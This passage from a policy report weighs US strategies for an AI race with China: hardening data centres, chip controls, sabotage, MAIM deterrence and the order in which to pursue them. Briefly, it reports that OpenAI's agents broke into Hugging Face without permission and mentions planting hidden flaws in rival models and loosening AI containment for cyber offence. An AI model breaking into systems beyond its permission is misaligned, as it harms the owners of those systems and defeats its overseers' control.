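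Some hardening is quick. Harris and Harris say a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the site's value, would fix the weakness behind the $20,000 attack. It would be unreasonable to delay that fix, whatever the other priorities are.

The highest level of protection, SL5, may be achievable sooner at some sites than at others. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says proven technologies already make it possible to build SL5 data centers for running finished models. The designs divide the system into strictly separated parts and use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Training a new model would need a different kind of site, but an automated AI researcher is a finished model, so a company could run one in such a building. Construction can take well over a year, so a company that started now might have one ready in the first half of 2028, about when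 OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. The designs protect a model against theft and tampering, but the building would need separate protection against missiles.

### How the strategies help and hinder one another

Denial limits how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run. It can also make each copy work less well, because a model usually gives better answers when it can use more compute on a problem. Harris and Harris think the United States might therefore get better results than a thief from the same model. They add that the thief saves the money it would have spent on training and can use it to improve the model. Chip controls limit how much compute that money can buy.

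Denial can also delay fortification. Data center operators told Harris and Harris that some of the components they need have no supplier outside China. If Beijing answered tighter chip controls by withholding those parts, hardened sites would take longer to build. Washington could reduce this risk by paying for stockpiles before tightening the controls further. It shouldn't wait for a completely independent supply chain, though, because that would take years and Chinese laboratories would be buying or renting chips the whole time.

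US sabotage can undo fortification if China retaliates against a company's most secure data center and forces the company to move its work, including the model weights, to a less secure site. Harris and Harris therefore want a country in a race to guard against theft and destruction at the same time. If neither side is racing, the company can keep the weights in a vault until the data center is repaired.

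A company may do better to build two fairly secure sites first, because one superb site and several weak ones would leave it nowhere safe to go after an attack. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) calls for governments to spread data centers out geographically now that they have become military targets. But intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between the parts of a dispersed cluster would be too vulnerable. A company could get much of the benefit of dispersal by keeping a second protected site for ordinary commercial models and moving its most valuable weights there only in an emergency.

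Offense can make AI harder to control. Harris and Harris mention that a national project might loosen the containment around its AI systems so that they could support offensive cyber operations. That looks like a serious risk, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any such permission. The brothers also warn that planting hidden flaws in a rival's models could make those models behave dangerously and set off runaway escalation, so an attack meant to gain time for safety could cause the kind of accident it was supposed to prevent.

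### The tension between hardening and deterrence

MAIM works only if every large project stays vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state hardened its projects while refusing inspections and ignoring lesser attacks, its rivals would have ample proof of hostile intent and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They also see the expense of hardening as useful because it takes resources away from the state's research.

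Hardening first could provoke an attack, even if the motive is purely defensive. If Chinese officials took the construction as preparation for a final sprint, they would have most reason to attack before it was finished and closed off their options.

MIRI's analysis suggests that hardening data centers could also increase the risk of war. MIRI distinguishes between threatening to make a project fail and threatening to punish the country behind it, and thinks sabotage could probably only delay a project. A state that wanted to deter a determined rival would therefore have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is far more likely to lead to war. Hardening would push states further in that direction by weakening the mildest threats first. Good defenses can stop covert sabotage and many cyberattacks, but few data centers could survive a missile.

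Leaving clusters open to a $20,000 attack would not be stable either. A terrorist group or a third country could carry one out, and the victim might blame its main rival. The United States could take a middle course by protecting its clusters against cheap attacks without trying to make them safe from China's armed forces. Supporters of MAIM could accept fences and spare parts, but they would find it much harder to accept clusters buried under mountains.

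Protecting weights from theft is easier to reconcile with deterrence because it leaves a training run open to sabotage. A physical limit on outgoing data would still let China follow the project's progress through short reports from spies. Full SL5 would hide much more, and a laboratory that hid its work completely would weaken MAIM unless it let inspectors in.

Some states might object even to protecting weights. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia seems unlikely to start such a war over data security alone, but the concern is a reason to combine better security with some assurance about how the United States will use its models.

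MAIM has its own ordering problem. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed it, says that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to enforce a limit it can't monitor, and it would need inspections to monitor the limit. MIRI would start with limits that outsiders can already observe fairly well, such as limits on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Monitoring would then come before threats, and well before anyone had a system worth attacking.

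### Which efforts compete and which can run in parallel

Money is probably the smallest source of conflict between these strategies. AI companies pay for most of their own security, sabotage would come out of intelligence budgets, and chip controls cost the government little, though they cost Nvidia sales. Harris and Harris say the government could hardly pay for the clusters, because the largest data center companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. They want public money to go to what investors neglect, including security. If security added 5 percent to the companies' spending, it would cost $15 billion a year, a large sum but one the federal government could afford.

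Equipment may be a tighter constraint than money. Gas turbines and many electrical components have long waiting lists, so when one company stores a spare, another can't use that part in a new cluster. Fortification therefore competes with rapid expansion even when companies can afford both.

Securing American data centers and attacking Chinese ones would compete most seriously for specialists' time. Harris and Harris think only people with experience of state operations and access to secret intelligence can find the worst weaknesses in American data centers. The United States would need many of the same people to prepare attacks on Chinese ones. Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency to work directly with every frontier laboratory, but the agency also spies on foreign networks and would presumably help plan any cyberattack.

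Software flaws present a similar choice. If American spies find a flaw in a program that both countries' laboratories use, they can tell its maker, which protects American clusters, or keep quiet and use it against Chinese ones. The government has a formal process for making such decisions. "Fortify first" would mean reporting more of these flaws, which would leave fewer for future sabotage.

Chip controls and fortification can run in parallel with little trouble, since the controls fall mostly to customs and licensing officers, and fortification mostly to engineers, guards and company security staff. Talks with China can continue alongside both, although Beijing will ask for chips in return for concessions. Sabotage is the hardest to combine with talks. If China discovered an American operation during negotiations, it would probably walk out, and it would have less reason to believe American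 promises afterwards.

Almost every plan also needs better intelligence about Chinese AI. It can show which American laboratory China has penetrated, where smuggled chips have gone and whether a Chinese project is close to success. Harris and Harris make this intelligence a top priority whatever else the government does. They suggest that it could even let the United States choose not to build superintelligence if control seemed unlikely. CNAS wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to artificial general intelligence and the main thresholds that frontier systems cross.

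### The order each position implies

The table shows the order each position implies and the kind of finding that should change it. Most entries in the last column are inferences from the arguments.

| Position | Order | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harjas | Secure the laboratories, then let them push the frontier | Laboratories repeatedly withstand realistic state-level tests, or theft turns out to add little to China's progress |
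| Aschenbrenner | Stop leaks, then tighten chip controls, while building quickly | Chinese researchers find most of the secrets themselves |
| Harris and Harris | Delay China, secure American research, then speed it up, with the first two overlapping | Sabotage brings only short delays, or tools for verifying an agreement become available |
| Anthropic | Tighten chip controls and stop distillation | Chinese-made chips become plentiful and good enough for frontier training |
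| Supporters of speed | Build and deploy models, adding security where it costs little time | Someone confirms the theft of a frontier model's weights |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Explain the threats and develop inspections, while avoiding provocative hardening | States move projects out of reach of sabotage, or AI systems can reach superintelligence in days |
| MIRI | Monitor and limit chips and compute before dangerous systems exist | Developers no longer need large concentrations of compute |
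| Supporters of agreed limits | Build tools for verification, then agree on limits | China cheats on an early agreement, or verification proves unworkable |

The CNAS report is missing from the table because the order it recommends depends on the stage of the competition. It describes four phases: both countries are pursuing artificial general intelligence, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. For now, besides its scenario exercise, it recommends keeping American technology out of China's AI development and opening diplomatic channels. It also recommends that the government prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. The report acknowledges that the phases may blur together if nobody can clearly see the technology emerge. A plan that waits for a particular phase could then start too late.

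A government can start these measures in one order and use them in another, which resolves some of the disagreement. Secure sites and chip controls may need a year or more to take effect, while sabotage may need only days once an agency has prepared it. Even a government that expected to rely mainly on sabotage in a crisis would therefore have to begin building secure sites first. Harris and Harris could accept most of that schedule, since they also want construction to start at once. They would disagree with supporters of hardening first over whether American agencies should attack Chinese projects in the meantime.

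With the numbers in the example, the agencies should hold back. Early attacks gain little while American clusters are poorly protected, and a small chance of war outweighs that gain. The answer would change if Chinese clusters were quickly becoming harder to sabotage, or if China were already sabotaging American ones. An intelligence service could check either condition fairly directly, but it could only estimate the chance of retaliation.

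Some recent evidence bears on whether agreed limits should come earlier. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may express only the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. Chinese companies don't seem to be planning to slow down either. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", so any limit on automated research would have to come soon to affect that model.
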